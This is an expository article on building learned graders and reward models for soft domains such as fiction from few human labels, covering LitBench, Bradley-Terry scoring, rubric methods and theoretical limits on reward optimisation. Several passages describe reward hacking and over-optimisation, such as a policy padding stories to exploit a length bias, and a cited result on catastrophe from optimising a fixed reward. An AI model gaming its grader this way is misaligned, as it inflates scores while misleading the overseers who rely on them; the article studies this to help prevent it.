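# Learned graders for soft domains: can a few human labels train a reliable judge of taste and judgment?

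## What a learned grader is and what it is asked to replace

A learned grader is a model that scores or compares pieces of work to predict what people would think of them. Developers use graders for work that no program can check, such as fiction, advice, design, and the choice of a research idea. Human judgment is the only standard for this work, and it is slow and expensive. A grader that has learned from a limited number of human judgments might supply the rest of the judgments needed to evaluate and train AI systems.

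Short stories make a good first case. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post premises, others answer with stories, and readers vote. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that answered the same prompt but differed clearly in votes, then read 50 of the pairs to see why one story had won. One winner told of a tyrant queen who overcame her opposition with absurd politeness, while one loser crammed in a soldier with a chip, a woman named Gabby, a shape-shifting monster and several others, and kept switching point of view. Features that a program can count did little to explain the votes. Some losing stories had grammatical errors, but such errors did not generally distinguish losers from winners. The longer story won 65% of the time in the raw data, so Fein and colleagues dropped pairs until long and short stories won equally often. Length could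 no longer explain readers' preferences in the pairs that remained.

### Soft domains and scarce labels

Fiction is a soft domain, meaning a field in which people judge the quality of work and no program or answer key can check it. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, developers can train a model on checkable answers. The model writes many solutions, a program checks each one against an answer key or a set of tests, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. Such a check takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. However, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found simple rule-based checkers surprisingly narrow even in structured fields, and instead used a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. This method covers many more tasks, but it still needs a reference answer, and a story prompt has none.

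Whether something is soft depends more on the question than on the subject. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a domain creative when people in the field decide what its products are worth, so they include mathematics and coding. The validity of a proof can be checked, but programs that tested correctness did barely better than guessing at predicting which of several answers people on a mathematics forum would accept. Across 42 prediction tasks, from story votes to paper prizes, programs captured between 13% and 80% of what the researchers call shared preference, which is roughly the part of people's choices that a model trained directly on the texts and the verdicts could predict.

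Human labels for soft questions are sparse in three senses. First, there are few of them relative to how much they have to describe. A label is usually a single choice between two texts, and even when annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale, developers commonly reduce it to a win or loss before training. Fein and colleagues assembled a training set of 43,827 pairs, which is large for the field, but at one bit per pair it holds less than six kilobytes of information about what readers like.

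Labels are also costly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that one comparison costs about $1 to $10 from a human and less than a cent from an AI model. He writes that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and that the buyer should expect to throw out much of the early material. Experts cost more. Votes collected from a website are cheaper, but people vote for reasons other than quality, and the voters are whoever happens to use the site.

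The third shortage is coverage, which is probably the hardest to fix with money. The training votes in LitBench are on stories that people posted before 2023. A grader trained on them must then judge a language model's writing, which changes with every round of training. This is why Lambert stresses collecting preferences on outputs from the model being trained, or from a close relative.

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so developers mostly ask people to compare answers, then train graders on those comparisons.

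### The kinds of grader

A reward model is a grader that learns from human comparisons to give each output a single number. Fein and colleagues built theirs by adding one small layer to a pretrained language model so that it produces a score instead of predicting the next word. They then trained all of its weights on the story pairs.

No reader ever supplied a score, so something has to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength. If the strength of A is exp(r_A), where r_A is A's score, then

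P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two stories have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring story's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, −log P, for the choices that people made. The loss is 0.31 when the story people chose scores 1 point higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

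The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two stories' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every story on one prompt changes no prediction. This is why, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out, a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. Using one number per story also creates deeper problems. If readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their preferences. A gap of zero can mean either that everybody finds two stories about equally good or that half the audience strongly prefers one and half strongly prefers the other. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, adds that preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how the question is put. The Bradley-Terry model is convenient and works better than these failings might suggest, but it discards real disagreement at the first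 step.

An LLM judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, either from a prompt alone or after training on labels. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns choosing the better of two websites, describes the trade-off between prompted judges and reward models. A prompted judge needs no training data and has the abilities of the newest models, but a reward model trained on enough examples from the field can be more accurate and cheaper to run. Prompted judges also have biases that readers don't share, such as favouring whichever candidate comes first or second, so the experimenters ran every comparison in both orders.

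Some LLM judges, called reasoning judges, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They use more computation, since they may write thousands of words for each verdict. Other judges work from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. They check each criterion in turn and add up the results to get a score. Rubrics are attractive because people can read them and argue with them.

A grader built from written criteria can pick a different winner from one that also learns directly from readers' verdicts. Spangher and colleagues gave one grader of each kind the same 22 stories about a necromancer. The first grader's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The second grader, which had also learned from readers' votes, chose a first-person account with no dialogue, which had full marks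 for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each grader ranked the other's favourite around tenth. No reader voted on these 22 stories, so the example doesn't show which grader had better taste. On stories that people wrote and readers did vote on, the second grader's top choice matched the readers' more often than the first grader's did.

### How a score becomes a reward

To train a model, called the policy, on a grader's scores, developers use the grader in place of an answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The policy writes eight different answers to a prompt, and an LLM judge rates each from 0 to 9. Whole-number scores would produce many ties, so the experimenters averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. The training algorithm then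 subtracts the average of the eight answers' scores from each score, divides by their spread, and adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so. No person needs to read the answers while the loop runs, and Liu and colleagues ran it for up to 1,200 steps, about 120 hours on a cluster.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to limit how far the policy's outputs move from those of the model that training started with. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which is calculated by comparing how probable each text the policy now writes is under the policy and under the starting model, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is zero when the two models write alike, and it grows as the policy comes to favour texts that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. The penalty keeps the policy closer to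 familiar kinds of text, where the grader's labels are more likely to apply. It is optional, and Liu and colleagues left it out after seeing no benefit. KL divergence can also be used to measure how much training for a higher score has changed a policy.

### Measuring and rewarding

The same grader can be used to measure finished work or to reward a model in training, and these uses are very different. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two existing models writes better advice, and neither was trained to score well with this grader. The grader will make mistakes, but if they fall evenly on both models, they will largely cancel over a thousand comparisons, and even a mediocre grader will usually identify the better model.

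With each update, a policy trained against a grader produces less of what the grader marks as a mistake or scores too low, and more of what it scores too high. Accuracy on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader will work as a reward. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning and non-reasoning judges trained on the same labels agreed with the reference scores about equally well but produced sharply different policies.

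To call a grader reliable, then, is to say that it passes four tests:

1. It matches people's choices on texts like those it learned from.
2. It goes on matching them on new kinds of text, such as another genre, or a model's writing where it had learned from people's.
3. It survives optimisation: when a policy trains against it, the work gets better by people's judgment as well as by the score.
4. Its failures can be noticed by someone who can afford only a few fresh labels.

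A grader's accuracy on one test is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. The best reward model that Fein and colleagues trained agreed with Reddit's votes on 78% of held-out pairs. They then had two OpenAI models write new stories and used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers who compared these preferred the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41%. Part of the drop must come from testing the reward model against single opinions instead of the pooled votes of many readers. Still, the workers were comparing its top choice with its bottom one, so a wider margin would have been reassuring. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports a larger drop for a widely used method of scoring stories, which was right on 94% of pairs in which AI models had written both stories, but on 54% of pairs with one story by a person and one by a model.

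The fourth test is easy to overlook because the grader's score is the only free measurement during training, and it rises whether the writing is improving or the policy is exploiting a weakness in the grader. To tell which is happening, the developer needs judgments from outside the grader, which are the labels the developer was trying to avoid buying.

### The hope and the worry

The hope that a few labels will be enough rests on pretraining. A language model trained on a great deal of fiction, along with reviews and arguments about it, may already have learned most of what determines readers' taste, so the labels would only need to bring that knowledge out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from other tasks that base models, which have had no further training, can match their tuned versions if given enough attempts. *Unsupervised Multimodal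 Reward Modeling* uses no human labels. Its grader for answers about images is a readout of a few thousand parameters on a pretrained model, and it beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 6.6 points on a standard benchmark.

The story data also fit the hope fairly well, because labels seem to matter less the more the model already knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a now-old Anthropic model, agreed with Reddit's votes 73% of the time when only prompted. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of labelled pairs reached 78%, just five points higher. That reward model was built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and it scored 20 points higher than a Llama of that size that was only prompted. But all of these figures come from fixed texts, and they bear on the first test only.

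The worry concerns the third. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. A grader's score reflects both the quality of a text and the grader's own error. In ordinary writing the errors are scattered, so the score tracks quality fairly well. But a policy that searches for high scores will find both better texts and texts that the grader scores too highly, and nothing in the training loop separates the two. If the second kind is easier to write, the policy will mostly write that.

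When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model without balancing story lengths, it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. It was still right about 70% of the time on the balanced test. That might be accurate enough for a rough comparison of two finished models, but using the grader as a reward would encourage a model to pad its stories.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of improving the work. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy can get worse even on the prompts it trained on, while its score on them keeps rising.

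## Ways to build a grader from few human labels

### Fitting a score to comparisons

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small scoring layer added. Fein and colleagues trained one of this kind on story pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls the scoring layer the head. The head's weights start random, so its scores are meaningless until it is trained.

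Each labelled pair shifts the weights to raise p, the Bradley-Terry probability of people's choice, and the size of the shift is proportional to 1 − p. A pair counts for 0.05 if the model already gave the winner a 95% chance, and for 0.73 if it gave the winner only a 27% chance. Most of the learning therefore comes from labels the model rated unlikely, and annotators' mistakes are among the most unlikely.

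This recipe needs a lot of labels, and not only for fiction. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose their pairs carefully and still needed about 40,000 to train reward models for general chat.

### Training a judge to reach the right verdict

An LLM judge can give verdicts before it has seen any labels, so training only has to correct it. The simplest method is supervised learning, which shows the judge two texts followed by the right verdict and adjusts its weights to make that verdict more probable. If the judge is meant to reason before giving a verdict, the training examples must also include written reasoning. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba write justifications for 3,000 pairs, then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from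 85.8% to 87.0%, a small gain, though the untrained judge already had good written criteria to work from.

Reinforcement learning can train a judge without examples of reasoning to copy. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) trained judges on 5,000 pairs. Each judge reasoned freely, then received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it did not. A second reward of the same size covered the output format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same pair. Developers use the same calculation to train a policy on a grader's scores.

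Suppose a judge reads one pair eight times and picks the right text five times. Leaving the format reward aside, the average reward is (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.97 = 0.77, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 0.25)/0.97 = −1.29. Training makes the words of the five correct attempts more probable and those of the three wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt had been correct, it would have received 2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so a correct attempt has more weight when it is rare. If all eight attempts agree, every number is zero and the label has no effect.

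This wastes some of the labels, since pairs that are very easy or too hard for the judge drop out. It also rewards luck, because a judge that guesses will be right half the time, and the reasoning before a lucky guess gets the same credit as sound reasoning.

How much the labels help depends heavily on the starting model. In Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments, training on 5,000 pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's average score on four benchmarks from 45.3% to 55.0%. The same recipe took Qwen3-8B from 75.0% to 74.7%, presumably because it had already learned what these labels could teach.

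A judge that scores one text at a time poses a further problem, because a preference between two texts doesn't determine what score either should get. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score each text several times. It rewards the judge for each score of the preferred text that is above the rejected text's average, and for each score of the rejected text that is below the preferred text's average. Averaging helps because a judge's scores are noisy. If the true gap between the texts equals one standard deviation of normally distributed noise, a score of the preferred text is higher than a single score of the rejected text 76% of the time, and higher than the average of eight such scores 83% of the time.

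### Writing the criteria down

Criteria can also come out of comparisons with no change to any model's weights. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), from researchers at Alibaba and Ant Group, assumes that people judge answers to very different questions by much the same standards, so that a few comparisons should be enough to reveal them. The method works as follows:

1. Qwen3-32B reads a prompt, two answers and the label, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
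2. The same model judges the pair again from the criteria, without the label. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria, for up to ten rounds. On HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons that people labelled, the criteria separated 86% of the pairs correctly at first and 96% by the end.
3. The surviving criteria go into a pool, which fills up with near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, and an algorithm picks, one by one, the criteria that most increase the volume the chosen vectors span.
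4. Pairs arrive in batches of ten until two rounds in a row add almost nothing to that volume. This took seven batches, or 70 of 4,626 pairs (1.5%).

The model then sorts the chosen criteria under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, full coverage, and fidelity to the story or context. Each heading has a few concrete checks.

With this list in its prompt, Qwen3-32B improved on four public sets of answers in which the better one is known: from 75.6% to 82.3% on RewardBench 2, from 85.7% to 88.1% on RM-Bench, from 75.7% to 80.9% on JudgeBench and from 93.0% to 93.8% on RewardBench. Putting five labelled examples in the prompt instead lowered the average by a point, so the written criteria helped where raw examples did not. The largest gain by far on RewardBench 2 was 25 points, on questions with several equally good answers.

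*Auto-Rubric* takes the early stop as evidence that preferences rest on a small core of criteria, but this doesn't follow, because the stopping rule measures how varied the criteria's wording is and doesn't measure accuracy. One model, Qwen, proposes all the criteria, so the pool would also stop growing if Qwen could no longer generate new ones.

Part of the levelling-off is built into the formula. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is

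C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

where E holds the vectors of the n chosen criteria and ε sets how fine a difference counts. Suppose every new criterion were as different as possible from all the others, with its vector at right angles to theirs. C would then be (n/2) log(1 + 1/(ε²n)), which still flattens out, at 1/(2ε²). How soon this matters depends on ε, but a falling gain can't by itself show that people have few criteria.

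A better test would run the same procedure with shuffled labels, or with none, and see how much accuracy survives. *Auto-Rubric* reports no such run. The nearest thing is its comparison with a general-purpose judging prompt that somebody wrote by hand, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that also condenses labelled pairs into principles. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks was:

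| Judge | No criteria | Hand-written prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.0% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 77.9% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 87.7% | 88.8% |

The hand-written prompt, which uses no labels, gives more than half of the gain for the three strongest or proprietary judges at the bottom. It gives almost none of the gain for the smaller Qwen models, so the procedure seems to find something useful for those models.

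The choice of model to propose the criteria also matters more than it would if the preferences alone determined them. GPT-4o scored 72.0% on RewardBench 2 without criteria, 74.5% with its own criteria, and 79.0% with criteria proposed by Qwen. *Auto-Rubric* rightly presents this as a sign that Qwen's criteria carry over well to other models, but it also means that two models can infer criteria of quite different value from people's choices.

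Other experiments bear on whether a short list of criteria is enough. Liu, Yan and colleagues deleted one or two criteria from each example in a training set where most examples had at least seven, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. That fits the idea that each choice depends on a few criteria, though these may differ between choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the method to multimodal tasks, found that going from one criterion to five added 0.4 points, from five to ten added another 1.9, and from ten to twenty another 2.3, with no sign of saturation. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) likewise got better results by adding criteria from new comparisons during training than by keeping a fixed list written by people.

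*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of producing reusable criteria on four preference datasets. Auto-Rubric's list gave the most accurate judge, at 68.7%. Another method's list covered the most independent dimensions, 18, but was no more accurate, so variety alone doesn't ensure accuracy. Even the best judge mispredicted nearly a third of the choices. Some of those errors must come from noise in the labels, but with so many, it is hard to believe that a handful of criteria captured most of what people want.

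The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because the benchmarks largely test following instructions, getting facts right and avoiding harm. It isn't surprising that criteria like "be accurate" and "do what was asked" work well there. The benchmarks provide very little evidence about why readers prefer one story to another.

### Learning which criteria to trust

Auto-Rubric uses the same list of criteria for every prompt. A grader can instead write new criteria for each prompt, but Kawabata and Sugawara found that simply asking a model for them does little good. On difficult pairs from RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, most such rubrics had little effect on the judge. They then had GPT-5 rate the rubrics and looked at 300 pairs with at least one good rubric and one bad one. The Qwen judge was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good one and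 49.3% with a bad one. Some of this difference comes from the rating method, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they separated the preferred answer from the other. Still, the drop below the no-rubric score suggests that a bad rubric can be worse than none.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly found that asking a model for criteria that discriminate well and give stable verdicts brought only limited gains. The best results came from also testing the candidate criteria on real responses.

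C2 uses ordinary preference labels to test whether a rubric helps or misleads the model. For each labelled pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics. The experimenters then measure how strongly the model favours the correct answer, first without a rubric and then with each one. This margin is the log-probability of the correct verdict minus that of the wrong one. A rubric counts as helpful if the margin is positive and higher than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if the margin is negative and lower than it was without one. If the margin without a rubric is 0.5, for example, a rubric that raises it to 1.2 is helpful, one that lowers it to −0.8 is misleading, and one that lowers it to 0.3 is neither.

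The strongest helpful rubric and the strongest misleading rubric then serve as training data. One model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. Reinforcement learning trains a judge to give the right verdict and to classify the rubric it receives as helpful or misleading. If the judge classifies the rubric as misleading, the system judges the pair again without it.

With 5,000 pairs, this method raised the Qwen judge's average from 74.7% to 78.5%, about what it reached with rubrics from a model four times its size. The Tulu judge went from 55.0% to 58.3%, far short of the 70.4% it reached with the larger model's rubrics. Leaving out the misleading examples hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method.

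One label can train a grader in several ways, because the developer can also use it to identify which of 16 explanations were good. But the developer learns nothing more about readers by reusing it. If the label is wrong, C2 will select the rubrics that best support it.

### Labels that nobody had to commission

Votes, citations and sales record judgments that people made for their own purposes. A developer can pair comparable items where one did clearly better than the other, as in LitBench, and train on the pairs just as it would on labels it had bought. With research papers, for instance, the developer should match papers by field and year, because citation habits differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

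Indirect labels such as forum votes cost almost nothing to collect, but it takes work to find out what else they measure. Fein and colleagues, for example, found that longer stories won more votes. Melikidze and colleagues describe indirect signals as noisy and note that developers who rely on them can't control which subjects they cover. An amateur fiction forum can supply plenty of votes on its stories, but it has none on business advice.

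A more common shortcut is to have a stronger model label the data. Melikidze and colleagues had a large language model score answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and treated the answer with the higher average as the preferred one. The 5,000 pairs behind C2 come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's labels to get their judge started. Much of the evidence on learning from few preferences therefore concerns a model's preferences rather than people's.

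Labels from a model are probably easier to learn than labels from people. Auto-Rubric's criteria could eventually explain 99% of GPT-4's choices, compared with 96% of people's. But a grader that agrees with the model that labeled its training data has learned to predict that model's choices, and someone still has to check those choices against people's. Only human labels make that check possible, though it may need fewer of them than training would.

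Melikidze and colleagues also tested a method that labels pairs without a judge. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Policies trained directly on these pairs did very well, but reward models trained on them gained only 10 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 28 for reward models trained on randomly chosen pairs labelled by a judge. A reward model can fit the judge-free labels by learning to recognise the larger Qwen model's answers, which doesn't help much in grading writing from other sources.

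A strong grader can also be combined with one that takes less compute. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model grades most cases during policy training, and a stronger judge grades those where the reward model's scores are uncertain.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If each label is expensive, it makes sense to collect the ones that will change the grader most. Asghari and colleagues added 100 extra heads to their reward model. The heads start from different random weights, so their predictions differ where the data doesn't yet determine the answer. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and the system selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the heads for labeling. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least useful was "Positive."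 and "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system produced a policy as good as one from standard training on 200,000. The thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels is an extrapolation. The tenfold reduction can't be credited to the choice of pairs alone, because the system also updated its policy and reward model continuously, while the standard version collected all its labels on the starting model's answers. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and scored the results.

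Melikidze and colleagues tested the effect of pair choice alone and found much smaller savings for graders. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed 40,000 to match the full set, a saving of about a third. Picking the most uncertain pairs raised RewardBench 2 scores by 29.7 points, compared with 27.8 for random picking, a difference within the experiment's noise. The best method, which selected pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other, raised scores by 33.9 points.

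That seems to contradict *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer beats the other. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.05 when one answer has a 95% chance of winning. But two almost identical answers also tie, and a label on them is useless. A good pair has to differ in ways the grader has not yet learned to weigh, and looking for large gaps may be a crude way to find such differences. Labellers also make fewer mistakes when the gap is large.

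*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection when training policies of up to 7 billion parameters, and active selection took about 20 times as long per round. The study chose pairs by the policy's uncertainty instead of a grader's, so it is weak evidence against the approach of Asghari and colleagues. The extra computing time would also matter less if each label cost $10. However, all three experiments used labels from models, and a person choosing between two equally good stories may be much less consistent.

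### What pretraining supplies

These methods differ in how much the grader must learn from the labels. A scalar reward model gets a rich representation of each text from pretraining, but it needs the labels to learn which features count as good. An LLM judge can already grade text without labels, so they serve to correct its mistakes. When a stronger model produces the labels, its judgments come from its own training, including any human feedback used in it. Found signals replace purchased labels, but the grader still has to learn the same things from them. Active selection uses the grader's existing representations to find examples where another label would help.

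Auto-Rubric uses the least information from its labels. Seventy choices between two answers contain at most 70 bits, while the finished criteria run to several hundred words. The answers themselves must have contributed some ideas, but nearly everything in the criteria was already in Qwen before it was given any labels. Five runs on different samples of pairs gave almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the method is stable and that it hardly matters which labels are used.

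This makes the recipes that use the fewest labels the least able to discover a preference that the pretrained model would not have suggested. If a magazine's readers love a quality that critics rarely describe, Auto-Rubric will find it only if Qwen proposes it. A reward model could learn to score that quality without naming it, but it might need tens of thousands of those readers' choices.

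## What theory says a limited number of labels can support

However a developer builds a grader, the labels used to build it limit how much it can improve a policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a limit from the number of comparisons. In the paper's model, the achievable improvement grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

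### A ceiling on improvement

The model leaves language out altogether. It has a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward, meaning the score people would give it. The rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Four more symbols complete the set-up:

- M is the number of comparisons people make. The developer picks the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about the rewards.
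- p is the share of the stock that is relevant to a given prompt.
- K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the trained policy may have, averaged over prompts.
- Δ is the gain, the average true reward of the trained policy's responses minus μ. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so it averages μ.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, with natural logarithms,

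Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof gives one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller one applies. Both use the standard fact that the average of exp(t(R − μ)) over normally distributed rewards R is exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t.

The limit from K also depends on a general property of KL divergence. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy.

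1. Set f = t(R − μ). The property becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
2. Divide by t to get Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
3. This holds for every t, so use the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ. The result is Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from M starts by counting the responses that people have judged.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt.
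2. A response that nobody compared has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it adds nothing. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, the amount by which the best relevant compared response exceeds μ (or zero if none does).
3. exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over those responses, because the best one is in the sum. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).
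4. Taking logarithms gives tΔ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Step 2 generously assumes that the policy has access to the exact reward of every response that anyone compared, so replacing each win-or-lose label with a perfect score would not change this limit. Within the model, the limit depends on how many texts people have judged.

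| Comparisons relevant to the prompt (pM) | Largest possible gain | Divergence budget at which the two limits meet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5σ | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 |

Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the maximum gain by only 1.5 standard deviations. If every response suited every prompt and each comparison cost $1, the low end of Lambert's estimate, the total cost would rise from $1,000 to $1 million. The result is fairly encouraging for small numbers of labels, because ten relevant comparisons already allow a gain of 2.5 standard deviations.

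Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near this ceiling by taking about √(2M) responses and having people compare every pair. With 500,000 comparisons, this ranks 1,000 responses, and the policy then picks the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. For a fixed p and large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. This also holds with noisy labels if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and there are enough comparisons for mistakes to average out.

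The practical advice is to increase K in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes labels. A larger one can't raise the ceiling, and if the grader is imperfect, it gives the policy more room to exploit the grader's errors. This is consistent with what *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured, where true reward rose and later fell. The advice covers how fast K should grow but not where it should start, because nobody knows p for real prompts.

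*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a much starker conclusion from a related model. It measures information about what people want in bits, and M win-or-lose labels supply at most M bits. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical number of bits. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces something valuable. In this model too, the amount of information about what people want determines how much optimisation is safe.

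### The test with language models

To check the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, instead of people to label pairs of responses to 1,000 chatbot prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. They trained Qwen reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as graders on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, each grader picked the response it scored highest out of N, with N as high as 8,192. The 70-billion-parameter model then scored the picked responses, and each grader's result was its highest average score at any N.

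For the smallest grader, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The same shape held for the larger graders, for a second way of optimising against the score, and for noisy labels, where sampling from the Bradley-Terry model reversed 33.6% of the verdicts.

That is good evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the predicted curve when the smallest grader had noisy labels. The two curves are almost linearly related over this range, so ten points can barely separate them. Tests on the larger graders with clean labels did favour the square root.

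Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, and the graders made one weight update per 600 comparisons. The smallest training set therefore covered two prompts and one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. Some of the apparent benefit of more labels may come from more varied prompts or longer training. Only 68 of the 1,000 training prompts asked for creative writing. The researchers found the best N by looking at the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, which a developer with only human judgments can't do. They leave tests with human labels and with actual policy training to future work.

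### What independence leaves out

The assumption I would worry about most in applying this law, if the choice were a developer's, is that responses have independent rewards.

In the theoretical model, a label gives no information about unlabelled responses. Applied strictly, the theoretical model predicts no gain in the experiment, because the graders chose among new responses to new prompts. The graders did improve, so they must have learned something general about the larger model's preferences. The proof doesn't explain why the curve fits.

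Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well labels carry over between prompts. But even at p = 1, its maximum, the formula counts only responses that people compared, so with no labels the ceiling is zero. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with Reddit's votes 73% of the time without training on any of them, so a policy that wrote several stories and kept the one Claude picked would presumably improve.

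A different toy model suits a pretrained grader better. Suppose quality is a weighted sum of features the grader can already detect, so the labels are needed only to estimate the weights. Suppose also that the grader's score and the true reward are jointly normal across the starting policy's responses, with correlation ρ. A policy that uses its whole budget K to raise the score then gains ρσ√(2K) in true reward. With ρ = 0.7 and K = 8, that is 2.8 standard deviations. In this model, the number of labels limits the gain only through ρ, which extra labels bring closer to 1.

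Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao that Bradley-Terry fitting converges when rewards are linear in known features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points to a similar result for neural networks that read embeddings. But Zhu, Jordan and Jiao found that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate can fail, while one trained on a cautious estimate succeeds if the labels cover the right responses.

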